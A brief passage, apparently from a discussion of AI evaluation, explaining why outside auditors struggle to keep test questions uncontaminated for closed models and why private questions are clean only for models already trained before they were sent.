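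An outsider also usually can't confirm that controls are clean for a closed model, because its training data is secret and later updates may add newer text. Private questions are the best defence, but they are hard to reuse. Once an auditor has sent them to the developer's service, the developer may have a copy, so the questions are certain to be clean only for models the developer had already finished training.
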